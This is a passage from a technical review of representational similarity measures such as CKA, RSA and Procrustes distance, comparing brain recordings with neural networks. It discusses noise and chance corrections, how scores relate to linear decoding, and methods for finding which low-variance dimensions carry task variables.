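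$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\approx\frac1n+\frac1m+\frac1\gamma.$$

The formula assumes that the true dimensionality, the number of stimuli and the number of neurons are all large, and that no stimulus or neuron has an unusually strong response. If the true dimensionality is 50, an experiment with 200 stimuli and 100 neurons will give an estimate of about 29. Variance therefore looks more concentrated in the leading components than it is.

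The usual estimate is biased because it averages products of responses in which the same stimulus or neuron sometimes appears twice. Chun and colleagues average only over distinct stimuli and neurons. To reduce the effect of noise, they multiply responses from two separate trials, because noise that is independent between trials averages out of the product. They tested the sampling correction on recordings from mice, macaques and humans, and the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they discarded more of each data set.

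This correction is worth making before concluding that a brain area has few dimensions, or that a network has more dimensions than the brain. But it gives only one number for the whole recording. Identifying which low-variance dimensions are signal rather than noise takes a separate analysis of repeated trials.

### Correcting for trial noise

**Cross-validated distances.** Noise increases the measured squared distance between two conditions by $2m\sigma^2$ on average, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of each neuron's averaged response. With 100 neurons and a noise variance of 0.1, a true squared distance of 4 will come out at about 24.

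To remove this bias, researchers split the trials into two halves, giving patterns $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each condition $i$, and compute

$$d_{ij}=(a_i-a_j)\cdot(b_i-b_j).$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so the product of the two noise terms averages to zero and the expected value of the estimate is the true squared distance. Individual estimates can be negative.

If the bias is equal for every pair of conditions, it changes an uncentred cosine between sets of distances but not their Pearson correlation. If some conditions have fewer trials or noisier responses, the bias is unequal and can change the correlation too. Cross-validation is therefore most useful in unbalanced experiments, or when researchers need to know whether a distance is truly above zero. It requires repeated trials and doesn't give low-variance dimensions more weight.

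**Whitening by the noise covariance** rescales activity by its trial-to-trial noise rather than its total variance. In the toy brain from the first section, choice had a variance of 9 and the rule had a variance of 1. If the noise variance is 1 along the choice direction and 0.04 along the rule direction, the rescaled variances are 9 and 25, and the rule's share of the total rises from 10% to 74%. If the rule direction were noisier than the choice direction, its share would fall.

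This method suits a small but reliable task variable better than full whitening does, because a dimension gains weight only if the experiment measured it well. But the noise is hard to estimate. A hundred neurons have 5,050 distinct noise variances and covariances, and errors in these can give too much weight to the wrong dimensions. The method is worth using when there are many trials, or when the researcher pulls the estimate towards a simpler one, such as one that assumes no noise correlations between neurons.

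Schütt and colleagues combine cross-validation with noise whitening in the crossnobis distance, which they recommend for most functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data.

Schütt and colleagues estimate the noise ceiling for RSA by computing two bounds. For the upper bound, they find the single table of distances that best fits all subjects, including the ones used for testing. For the lower bound, they find the best table for some subjects and test it on the others. The true model's expected score should lie between the two.

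A ceiling is easy to compute with data from several subjects, and without one it is hard to tell whether 0.6 is a poor score or nearly the best possible. But the ceiling weights dimensions the same way the score does. In the three-component example, losing the smallest component lowers CKA by only about 0.0001, so a network without that component could reach the ceiling even if only that component encoded the rule. This kind of ceiling also treats real differences between individuals as noise.

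### Correcting for chance similarity

CKA can be high for two wide networks because of the diagonal of $XX^\top$, which contains each pattern's inner product with itself. In a wide network with many independent dimensions, these entries are large and nearly equal, while different patterns are nearly orthogonal. Both networks' matrices are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and so similar to each other.

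Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of systems that share some real signal but whose true CKA can be as low as one likes. They prove that, with a fixed number of stimuli, the measured CKA still approaches 1 as the systems get wider.

*Debiased CKA* sets the diagonal entries to zero and adjusts the remaining sums so that each is an unbiased estimate of its true value. It takes very little computation and is worth using when there are about as many units as stimuli, or more. Its score can be slightly negative for unrelated systems. It doesn't remove trial noise, which adds variance to the recordings however many stimuli there are.

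The shuffling baseline from the previous section, or *permutation baseline*, works for any measure and needs only a few hundred shuffles. Gröger and colleagues take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 thus becomes 0.20.

Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. This raises the score, because a deeper network has more chances to match well by luck. Researchers can correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the data, with a new shuffle each time that is the same for all layers, and comparing the real best match with the best match from each shuffle.

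In 2026, Gröger and colleagues used this procedure to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions, and measured how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs.

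| Measure | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the average fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models share. Its chance level depends on the numbers of neighbours and items, not on network width, so calibration hardly changed it. Debiased CKA still had a clear trend before calibration, probably in part because debiasing corrects each pair of layers but not the search for the best pair.

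Calibration undermined the evidence that overall similarity grows with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, which is evidence that the models have something in common. These results compare models with each other, but the same biases apply when a researcher ranks networks of different sizes by their similarity to a brain.

Calibrating linear CKA with 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it. The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. For the Mante recordings, it should move whole conditions and keep their 15 time bins in order, since shuffling individual rows would destroy the smoothness of activity over time and set the baseline too low. Calibration changes a measure's zero point but not how it weights dimensions.

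### Irrelevant activity can make CKA too low

Chance overlap makes scores too high, but activity unrelated to the task can also make them too low. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) met this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. To train networks to solve tasks in new ways, they penalised each new network for being similar to an earlier one. They noticed that with some measures, a network could avoid the penalty by copying the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

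The toy brain shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network copies both of its neurons exactly and adds a third unit that varies at random with a variance of 30. The CKA between brain and network is

$$\frac{9^2+1^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+1^2+30^2}}=0.29.$$

A decoder can read the rule from this network perfectly. The toy network in the first section did not encode the rule at all, and its CKA was 0.99.

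Qian and Pehlevan show that when the irrelevant activity is strong and spread over many dimensions, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the two networks share and $n$ is the number of rows. With three shared dimensions and 1,080 rows, this limit is about 0.05. They conclude that RSA with an uncentred cosine also falls towards zero, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The formula reduces to the average distance in the original network divided by the root-mean-square distance, and that ratio doesn't shrink as conditions are added. RSA with centred distances does fall, because it is identical to CKA.

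Adding irrelevant activity to a network lowers linear predictivity in only one direction. The original network can't predict the added activity, but the enlarged network still predicts the original perfectly, so Qian and Pehlevan used that direction for their penalty. They note that CCA would also have avoided the problem, with slightly more computation. When a network has a low CKA with the brain, a cross-validated regression from network to brain is therefore worth running before concluding that the network lacks something.

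### Voxel averaging and the population mean

In fMRI, the columns of the response matrix are voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel's signal is roughly a weighted average of their activity, with no negative weights, so the rule's effects add up if it raises the activity of all the neurons but mostly cancel if it raises half and lowers the other half.

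Suppose a voxel draws its weights $w_j$ independently from a distribution with mean $\bar w$, and that neuron $j$ differs by $\delta_j$ between two conditions. The expected squared difference in the voxel is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_j w_j\delta_j\big)^2\Big]=\operatorname{Var}(w)\sum_j\delta_j^2+\bar w^2\Big(\sum_j\delta_j\Big)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the changes cancel across neurons. When all $N$ neurons change by the same amount, it is $N\bar w^2/\operatorname{Var}(w)$ times as large as the first. For 10,000 neurons with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, a change in the population mean therefore counts about 30,000 times as much as an equally large change that cancels. The imbalance is probably smaller in real voxels, because neighbouring neurons often respond alike.

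Subtracting the average across voxels from each condition's pattern corrects this. It has the same effect as shifting each neuron's weights so that they average zero across voxels, which removes the last term. The subtraction doesn't completely remove a uniform rise in neural activity, because some voxels have larger total weights than others.

Subtracting each pattern's mean is easy and usually worth doing for fMRI distances. It is unnecessary for recordings of single neurons, because a random sample of neurons doesn't overweight the population mean. The correlation distance includes the same subtraction but also divides by the strength of each pattern, so two weak patterns can appear far apart because of noise alone. Neither method recovers signals that averaging has made weaker than the scanner's noise.

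### Testing dimensions one at a time

All of these remedies still produce a single score for many dimensions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, instead separate the dimensions before testing any of them. Their method, SRF, starts from a table $S$ of similarities between stimuli and looks for a matrix $W$ with no negative entries such that

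$$S\approx WW^\top.$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, such as "animal" or "round", and each row gives the strength of one stimulus on every dimension. The method holds out some of the similarities and chooses the number of columns that best predicts them.

In ordinary RSA, a researcher tests a hypothesis about one property by correlating the table of similarities it predicts with the full table. If the three components in the running example were three such properties, their tables would have cosines of 0.995, 0.10 and 0.01 with the full table, even without noise. The test for the smallest property would therefore have very little signal to detect. SRF compares each property with its best-matching dimension, so the other properties no longer dilute its signal.

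In one set of simulations comparing RSA and SRF, Mahner and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 objects and five dimensions from an existing model of human similarity judgements, added noise to the similarities, and counted how often each method detected the true dimensions. To avoid an unfair advantage, they matched each object's dimensions using only the other objects. RSA's statistical power, the fraction of true dimensions it detected, dropped sharply for low-variance dimensions, while SRF's remained high.

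The simulations still favoured SRF, because the researchers gave it the correct number of dimensions and generated the data in the form it assumes. In separate simulations, SRF recovered dimensions less accurately when they were diffuse and overlapping. Prefrontal neurons often respond to mixtures of task variables, so the rule in the dots task might not appear as a separate dimension.

SRF also analyses each data set separately, so comparing a brain with a network requires matching their dimensions afterwards. That effort is worthwhile when the important dimensions are unknown, or when similarity judgements are the only data. In the dots task, the researcher knows which rule applied on every trial and has the neural responses, so a decoder is a simpler and more direct test.

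## What a score implies about the information that can be decoded

Similarity scores are related to decoding, even though they don't test a specific variable as a decoder does. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA is an average over decoders for a very large set of made-up variables. We can use their proof to work out how much a high score implies about one real variable, such as the rule in the dots task.

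### Similarity scores as averages over decoders

Start with a single target $z$, a list with one number for each of the $n$ rows of the response matrix. For the rule, $z$ would be +1 wherever the colour rule applies and −1 wherever the motion rule applies. A linear readout of the brain is $Xw$, where $w$ holds one weight per neuron. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G_X w,\qquad G_X=aC_X+bI,\qquad C_X=\frac1n X^\top X.$$

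The first term rewards a readout that rises and falls with the target. The second term penalises the variance of the readout, scaled by $a$, and large weights, scaled by $b$. One can think of the variance penalty as reflecting the energy a downstream neuron would use, and the weight penalty as reflecting the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. With $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$, this is ordinary ridge regression.

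Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^*=\frac1n G_X^{-1}X^\top z$, so the best readout is

$$Xw^*=K_Xz,\qquad K_X=\frac1n XG_X^{-1}X^\top.$$

The same steps give the network's best readout of the same target, $K_Yz$. The inner product of the two readouts, $z^\top K_XK_Yz$, is large if both are strong and they rise and fall together.

Now replace the rule with random targets, giving every row an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$, and the average inner product is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $K_XK_Y$. Dividing by the corresponding values for each system compared with itself gives

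$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}.$$

If the penalty applies only to the weights, $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^\top$ and this expression is linear CKA. If it applies only to the variance of the readout, the inverse covariance cancels the singular values and leaves $K_X=U_XU_X^\top$. The expression is then the mean squared canonical correlation, provided the two systems have the same number of independent dimensions.

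Two less common measures fit the same scheme. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduced a distance based on the difference between two ridge regression readouts. The effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) is an average inner product without the normalisation. The last column of the table gives each measure's value when the earlier three-component recording (variance shares 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01) is compared with a copy that has noise in place of the second component.

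| Penalty on | $a$ | $b$ | What is averaged | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0 | any positive value | inner product, normalised | Linear CKA | 0.99 |
| Readout variance | 1 | 0 | inner product, normalised | Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | $\lambda$ | squared difference | Squared GULP distance | 0.45 at $\lambda=0.1$ (0 for identical systems) |
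| Weight size, scaled to the data | 0 | $\operatorname{Tr}(C_X^2)/\operatorname{Tr}(C_X)$ | inner product | ENSD | 1.21 (1.22 for identical systems) |

### One task can be the exception

A high average is compatible with a complete failure on one target. To see how this happens in the example, scale $K_X$ so that its trace is 1 and take three targets, each of length 1 and each lying along one component. With CKA's penalty, the brain's readout of the target on component $i$ has length $p_i$, the component's variance share. The inner products between the brain's readouts and the altered copy's are:

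- first component: $0.90^2=0.81$
- second component, which carries the rule: about 0, where an identical copy would give $0.09^2=0.0081$
- third component: $0.01^2=0.0001$

Dividing the sum of these inner products by the sum for an identical copy gives the CKA of 0.990 found earlier. The rule could not have contributed more than 1% of that score. Decoding also helps explain CKA's quadratic weighting. Reading out a small component at full strength requires large weights, which the penalty discourages, so both systems' readouts of it are weak, and the inner product multiplies the two weak readouts together.

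For the rule alone, the natural summary is the cosine between the two readouts, which would be about 0.03 by chance with 1,080 rows. The result for the rule is therefore about as far as it could be from the average over random targets.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams also give formulas for the extremes. Only the symmetric part of $K_XK_Y$ affects $z^\top K_XK_Yz$, so over all targets of length 1 the best and worst alignments are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

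$$\tfrac12\left(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X\right).$$

In the example, the largest value is 0.81 and the smallest is about zero. The worst case can also be negative. If two systems have one dimension each and their activity correlates at 0.5, CKA is 0.25, the best case is 0.375 and the worst is −0.125. The worst target rises with the first system's activity and falls with the second's, so the two readouts point in opposite directions.

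The worst case has limited use as a test because, with centred data, it is never above zero, even for two identical systems. Neither system can decode a target that is the same in every row. A researcher interested in the rule gets a more useful test by using the rule itself as $z$ in $z^\top K_XK_Yz$, and the paper suggests fixed targets of this kind for hypothesis-driven comparisons.

Random targets are also an odd stand-in for real tasks. In the Mante data, a random target would usually change from one 50-millisecond time bin to the next, while the rule stays fixed for the whole trial. Standard CKA corresponds to targets with identity covariance, but a researcher can instead choose a covariance $K_z$ that gives related conditions related targets. The average then becomes $\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y)$.

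Even for the right target, agreement between readouts isn't the same as successful decoding. Take the toy brain from the first section, whose two neurons follow choice (±3) and rule (±1), and the toy network that follows only choice. Code both variables as +1 or −1, and suppose that the two codes match in 60% of conditions instead of half. With CKA's penalty, the brain's readout of the rule is proportional to

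$$1.8\times\text{choice}+1\times\text{rule},$$

because the strong choice signal leaks in through its small correlation with the rule. The network's readout is $1.8\times\text{choice}$. The cosine between them is 0.90, although the network doesn't encode the rule. The brain's readout is poor too: its sign always follows the choice, so it gets the rule right in only 60% of conditions, while an ordinary linear classifier would get it right every time. Penalising only the variance of the readout removes the leak and lowers the cosine to 0.20.

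### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

The Procrustes distance $\mathcal P$ is the distance between two clouds of points after the best rotation. For clouds scaled to a total variance of 1, the 2023 paper by Harvey and colleagues gives the conversion $\mathcal P^2=2(1-\text{NBS})$. An NBS of 0.91 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

To connect this distance to decoding, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams use the average squared difference between the two readouts, which for random targets is

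$$D^2=\mathbb E\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2=\lVert K_X-K_Y\rVert_F^2,$$

where $v^*$ holds the network's best weights. With CKA's penalty and both traces scaled to 1, they prove that

$$\frac{\mathcal P^4}{R}\ \le\ D^2\ \le\ \frac{4\mathcal P^2-\mathcal P^4}{R},\qquad R=\frac{\left(\sum_i|\delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2},$$

where the $\delta_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X-K_Y$. $R$ is the participation ratio. In the previous section it counted the dimensions of a recording, and here it counts the dimensions over which the mismatch is spread. If $k$ eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero, $R=k$. It is never below 2 here, because the two traces are equal and the positive and negative eigenvalues must cancel.

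Since $R$ is at least 2, the right-hand side gives $D^2\le2\mathcal P^2$, so a small Procrustes distance implies a small average decoding distance. Intuitively, if a rotation brings every point in the network's cloud close to the corresponding point in the brain's cloud, the inner products between conditions must be nearly the same in both, and those inner products determine the readouts.

The reverse fails when the mismatch is spread across many components, because Procrustes distance can accumulate small mismatches, while the decoding distance squares each one before adding it. The two earlier examples show this effect. Noise replaces one component that holds 9% of the variance in one example, and fifty components that hold 1% each in the other.

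| Variance replaced by noise | $\mathcal P$ | $R$ | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component of 9% | 0.42 | 2 | 0.016 |
| Fifty components of 1% | 1.00 | 100 | 0.010 |

The second network has lost half the variance, yet its average decoding distance is smaller than the first network's. Both examples lie exactly on the lower bound, so it can't be tightened in general. The result also explains why Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score came with a high CKA score, but not the other way round.

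The bound also limits the difference on a single task, but only weakly. $D^2$ equals the sum of the squared readout differences over any $n$ mutually orthogonal targets of length 1, so the squared difference for any one target of length 1 is at most $D^2$. This kind of uniform guarantee motivated GULP. Boix-Adserà and colleagues define their distance as the largest difference over all targets of limited size, but their formula computes the sum, which is, strictly speaking, an upper limit on the largest difference.

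In the first example, the guarantee is that the squared difference between the readouts of the rule is at most 0.016. That is about twice the squared length of the brain's whole readout of the rule, 0.0081, so the guarantee does not rule out losing that readout entirely. If a researcher knew only $\mathcal P$ and $R$, the upper limit on $D^2$ would be even weaker, at 0.34. The rule is also far from typical, since with 1,080 rows its squared difference is about 540 times the average over targets of the same length.

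Whitening both systems first would make the guarantee more useful for small components, because the brain's readouts along all its components would then be equally strong. But components made mostly of noise would also count as much as the others, as described in the previous section.

### Complete recoverability is a different condition from a high score

A recent theorem seems to contradict all this. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that if two systems are representationally similar, they are also similar with respect to every task derived from the input. The cue in the dots experiment is part of the input, so the theorem should cover the rule.

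Their framework rests on *usable information*, the amount by which a given class of predictors can reduce uncertainty about a variable. If the class contains only linear predictors, a variable that the neurons encode in a complicated way may have little usable information even though the activity determines it completely. In the simplest version of the theorem, with no limit on the predictors, two systems are representationally similar if neither has any information about the stimulus that the other lacks:

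$$I(\text{stimulus};Y\mid X)=I(\text{stimulus};X\mid Y)=0.$$

They are functionally similar for a task if the same holds with the task variable in place of the stimulus.

For linear decoders, this is the first section's guarantee for perfect linear predictivity, applied in both directions. The guarantee extends to any class of predictors where a mapping followed by a decoder is also in the class.

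In this theorem, "similar" means perfectly equivalent, as Almudévar and Ortega point out in a footnote, so there is no contradiction. The altered copy in the three-component example fails this condition despite its CKA of 0.990, because the second component cannot be recovered from noise. A component's size strongly affects the score but does not affect whether the component can be recovered, so losing one with a millionth of the variance would also break the guarantee.

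The condition can also hold when the score is very low. The previous section's two networks meet it, but their CKA is only 0.02 because colour accounts for 99% of the variance and motion for 1% in one network, and the reverse in the other. *Contravariance Theory* proves more generally that pairs of networks that compute the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

No brain recording will meet the condition exactly, because responses vary from trial to trial, and the proofs assume that each system responds to a stimulus in the same way every time. Almudévar and Ortega tested what happens just short of perfect recoverability, using 58 trained image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they trained a simple map from one layer to the other, fed the result into the second network's classifier, and compared its accuracy with the original. They also measured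 the share of one layer's variance that the other could reconstruct. As that share approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept their accuracy.

This is decent evidence that when similarity is very high, information about the main task is usually preserved. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the reconstruction score ($R^2=0.94$), so the finding probably extends to CKA in those networks. But the networks had been trained to separate the same categories used in the test, and those categories may well account for much of the variance. The experiment didn't test variables like the rule, which a network might need but encode only weakly.

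If two systems carry identical information about a detailed variable, they also carry identical information about anything that can be computed from it. A brain and a network that are equivalent for telling apart all 72 conditions in the Mante experiment are therefore equivalent for colour, motion and the rule. Equivalence for the monkey's choice wouldn't guarantee equivalence for the rule, because the rule can't be computed from the choice alone.

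### Where linear readouts fall short

The result linking scores to decoding is about linear regression, but researchers usually decode the rule with a classifier. For linear regression, Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave random numerical labels to 5,000 images, fitted ridge regressions from 37 pretrained networks, and compared the networks' predictions on new images. GULP predicted which pairs of networks would differ most, and did so best when its $\lambda$ matched the one in the regression. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, the kind of classifier Cloos and colleagues used for the rule, GULP did not predict performance.

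Linear readouts also miss information that a population encodes nonlinearly. In the original toy experiment, choice and rule vary independently. The two neurons completely determine a target $z$ that is +1 when the choice and rule codes match and −1 when they differ, but $X^\top z=0$, so the best linear readout is zero. More generally, *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that none of the common measures is well suited to activity that lies on strongly curved surfaces.

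In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compared subsets of recorded neurons with the full population. They chose some subsets to span the whole range of response types and others to cluster around a few. RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum for both kinds of subset in nearly all the data sets. But for one set of responses to gratings in mouse visual cortex, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each response by the labelled responses most like it, fell from 0.80 with the spread-out neurons to 0.20 with the clustered ones.

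Decoding results also apply only to the stimuli tested. In a second experiment, Bertram and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units in some of them to specialise in single digits. The specialised and ordinary networks were both about 98.5% accurate, and both had an average CKA of 0.976 with the ordinary networks, computed on sharp images. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks averaged 28% accuracy and the ordinary ones 32%, a modest difference that was not reflected in the CKA scores.

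## Finding which dimensions of the recordings carry the task variable

How a similarity measure weights the dimensions of a recording affects its sensitivity to the task rule only if the rule lies along dimensions with little variance. The worked examples place the rule there by design. In real data, a researcher can check where it lies using only the recordings and a decoder.

### Decoding from a growing number of components

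The usual check goes like this:

1. Compute the principal components of the recording from the training conditions.
2. Keep the activity along the first $N$ components and drop the rest.
3. Decode the task variable from what remains, testing on held-out conditions.
4. Raise $N$ and plot the accuracy at each step, next to the cumulative variance share.

In the three-component example, the components have variance shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second one carries the rule. Accuracy is 0.5 at $N=1$ and 1 at $N=2$.

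Cloos and colleagues ran this test on the prefrontal recordings of Mante and colleagues and on frontal eye field recordings that Siegel, Buschman and Miller published in 2015. Both data sets come from dots tasks. The frontal eye field helps direct eye movements, and its data set covers 1,220 neurons, 42 conditions and 11 time bins, with 278 components accounting for 99% of the variance. Cloos and colleagues reduced each of the four task variables to two values. In both data sets, at least several components were needed to capture all the information about these variables.

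A network that matched only the first one or two components of either recording would therefore miss some task information. But "several" is far fewer than 278 or 448, so this result doesn't show that the rule lies deep in the tail.

In the prefrontal data, accuracy at decoding the rule even rose slightly when Cloos and colleagues left out the smallest components. Those components may be mostly noise, but the classifier may also have had too little data to use them. Each time bin had its own classifier, trained on about 58 conditions. With 57 or more components, a linear classifier can usually separate 58 conditions perfectly whatever their labels, so it can fit noise as easily as signal.

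For a variable with two equally common values, there is a quicker way to see where it lies. Code it as a list $z$ of +1s and −1s, and let $\rho_i$ be the correlation between $z$ and the activity along component $i$. Since the components are uncorrelated with each other,

$$R^2=\sum_i\rho_i^2,\qquad \text{variance share of }z=\sum_i p_i\,\rho_i^2 .$$

The first sum measures how well a linear regression on all the components predicts the variable, and the second measures how much of the recording's variance the variable explains. In the example, $\rho_2=1$ and the other correlations are zero, so the first sum, $R^2$, is 1 and the second, the share of variance, is 0.09. Only the second sum depends on the size of each component, so a variable can be easy to decode and still explain little of the activity.

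A bar chart of $\rho_i^2$ shows which components carry the variable. Small chance correlations add up over hundreds of components, so a permutation baseline is useful here too.

It also helps to drop the first $N$ components and decode from the rest. If accuracy stays high, the small dimensions carry the variable too, even if the large ones alone are enough to decode it.

All these tests describe condition averages. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their units in separate sessions, so their data can't show how noise shared between neurons would affect decoding on a single trial.

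### Methods that start from the task variables

Principal component analysis ignores which condition each row came from, so one component can mix several task variables. In the prefrontal data, Mante and colleagues found that choice, motion, colour and rule were each spread over several components. They separated them with *targeted dimensionality reduction*:

1. For each unit, regress the firing rate on all four variables. This gives each unit four coefficients.
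2. Collect the rule coefficients of all the units into one vector. This is the direction in which population activity moves when the rule changes and the other variables stay fixed. Do the same for the other three variables.
3. To reduce noise, keep only the part of each vector that lies within the first 12 principal components.
4. Adjust the four vectors so that they are at right angles to each other.

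The resulting axes were reliable. When Mante and colleagues split the trials in two and analysed each half separately, the population responses from one half explained 94% of the variance in those from the other.

In one of the two monkeys, however, units that responded to colour tended to respond to choice in a similar way. After the axes were made orthogonal, the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance, even though this monkey could judge colour when the rule required it. When a targeted axis explains little variance, the reason may therefore be that its variable overlaps with another one.

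Step 3 keeps only the 12 components with the most variance, so if the rule lay entirely outside them, the method would remove it before finding its axis. Anyone looking for low-variance task dimensions should repeat the analysis with more components or without that step.

*Demixed PCA* avoids this problem by splitting the data before reducing them. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, divide the response matrix into parts by averaging. For the rule and the choice in the dots task, the split would be

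$$X=X_{\text{time}}+X_{\text{rule}}+X_{\text{choice}}+X_{\text{rule}\times\text{choice}}+X_{\text{rest}}.$$

$X_{\text{time}}$ is the average over all conditions in each time bin. $X_{\text{rule}}$ is the difference between that average and the average under each rule, and $X_{\text{choice}}$ is the same for each choice. The interaction term holds whatever depends on the particular combination of the two. For each part $\phi$, the method then finds two matrices that minimise

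$$\lVert X_\phi-X D_\phi F_\phi\rVert_F^2 .$$

$D_\phi$ combines the neurons' activity into a few components, and $F_\phi$ predicts the neurons' activity from those components. Ordinary PCA solves the same problem with all of $X$ as the target and $F=D^\top$. Here the target for the rule is only the activity that depends on the rule, so the best $D_{\text{rule}}$ cancels as much of the other activity as possible. The problem can be solved exactly, without an iterative search.

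If all combinations of rule and choice are equally common, the parts are uncorrelated and their variance shares add up to 1. The rule's share is then $\lVert X_{\text{rule}}\rVert_F^2/\lVert X\rVert_F^2$. This share includes effects of the rule that change during the trial, which the single list $z$ would miss.

Kobak and colleagues applied different methods to recordings of 832 prefrontal neurons, made while monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. Targeted dimensionality reduction gave one axis for the first vibration and one for the decision, which together explained 22% of the variance. The first six principal components explained 69%, but they mostly reflected changes over time, and several mixed signals related to the vibration and the decision.

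Like any decoder, demixed PCA can fit noise, so researchers usually add a penalty. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) uses one to limit the influence of noise in low-variance dimensions.

### What the largest components of recordings contain

Much of a recording's variance can come from a *condition-independent signal*, which changes over time in the same way in every condition. In *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016) found a very large one. Two monkeys reached for targets on a screen, either directly or around virtual barriers. Most of the six data sets had 27 combinations of target and barriers, and one had 108. Kaufman and colleagues applied an earlier version of demixed PCA to recordings from motor and premotor cortex to separate activity that depended only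 on time from activity that depended on the reach.

In every data set, the largest component was almost the same for all reaches, with 89% to 98% of its variance depending on time alone. Together, the condition-independent components accounted for 49% to 77% of the variance that the analysis captured. This shared pattern was hard to see in single neurons because nearly all of them responded differently to different reaches.

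The method didn't create this signal. When Kaufman and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with random activity of similar smoothness, 1,000 times for each data set, no component had more than 18% condition-independent variance.

The largest component changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved. On single trials, the time of this change had a correlation of about 0.8 with the monkey's reaction time. The component contains a lot of information about when the monkey will move and almost none about which movement it will make. The first principal component pointed in nearly the same direction (5 degrees away on average) and predicted reaction time almost as well.

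Kaufman and colleagues found a direction of activity that predicted hand speed with correlations between 0.66 and 0.83, but activity along it had only 4% to 16% as much variance as the largest component. A network could therefore fail to reproduce most of the activity along this direction with little effect on its CKA.

A model that reproduced only the condition-independent signal, with no information about individual reaches, would have an NBS of 0.70 to 0.88 with the captured activity. This is one reason to compare scores with a baseline built from condition averages. Subtracting the average over conditions from each time bin removes the condition-independent signal before scoring. This is reasonable when asking which reach the monkey is making, but it would discard the main evidence about when the reach begins.

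Other recordings contain similar signals. In the dots task, the principal components of the prefrontal data capture changes over time that are common to all conditions, while the four task axes do not. *Movement-specific signaling is differentially distributed across motor cortex* (2022) found that when mice pushed or pulled a lever, most neurons in one deep layer of motor cortex responded similarly to both movements, and only a minority responded differently.

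Movements unrelated to the task are another large source of variance. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) imaged the upper surface of the cortex in mice that reported whether a light or sound was on the left or right. They filmed the animals and fitted a linear model that predicted cortical activity from task events, the movements the task required, and all other movements, such as whisking. The full model explained 41% of the variance.

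The drop in explained variance when a group of variables was shuffled in time measured what that group added. The drop was 17.8 percentage points for the unrequired movements, 3.6 for the required movements and 2.9 for the task variables. The last figure is a lower limit on the task's contribution, because movements often coincide with task events. On their own, the task variables explained 17.6% of the variance.

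Averaging over trials removes only some of this activity, because many of the movements the task did not require happened at consistent times in the trial. Those movements predicted part of the trial-averaged activity. A matrix of condition-averaged responses, like the one from the dots task, can therefore still contain variance from fidgeting.

Recordings of about 11,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex contain a large movement signal, even when the animal sits in the dark. Facial movements predict 21% of the variance in the 128 largest shared dimensions of this spontaneous activity. When images appear, the movement signal continues, and the response to the images is added to it along almost entirely separate dimensions. The two sets of dimensions share only one direction, which roughly tracks the average activity of the population.

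A decoder can exploit this separation. A linear classifier distinguishing 32 images misclassified 10% of them when it used 32 stimulus dimensions and 57% when it used 32 movement dimensions, which was no better than using randomly chosen dimensions. Large movement signals therefore needn't make images hard to decode, although they can lower a similarity score, as any irrelevant activity can.

### Networks that use two features equally

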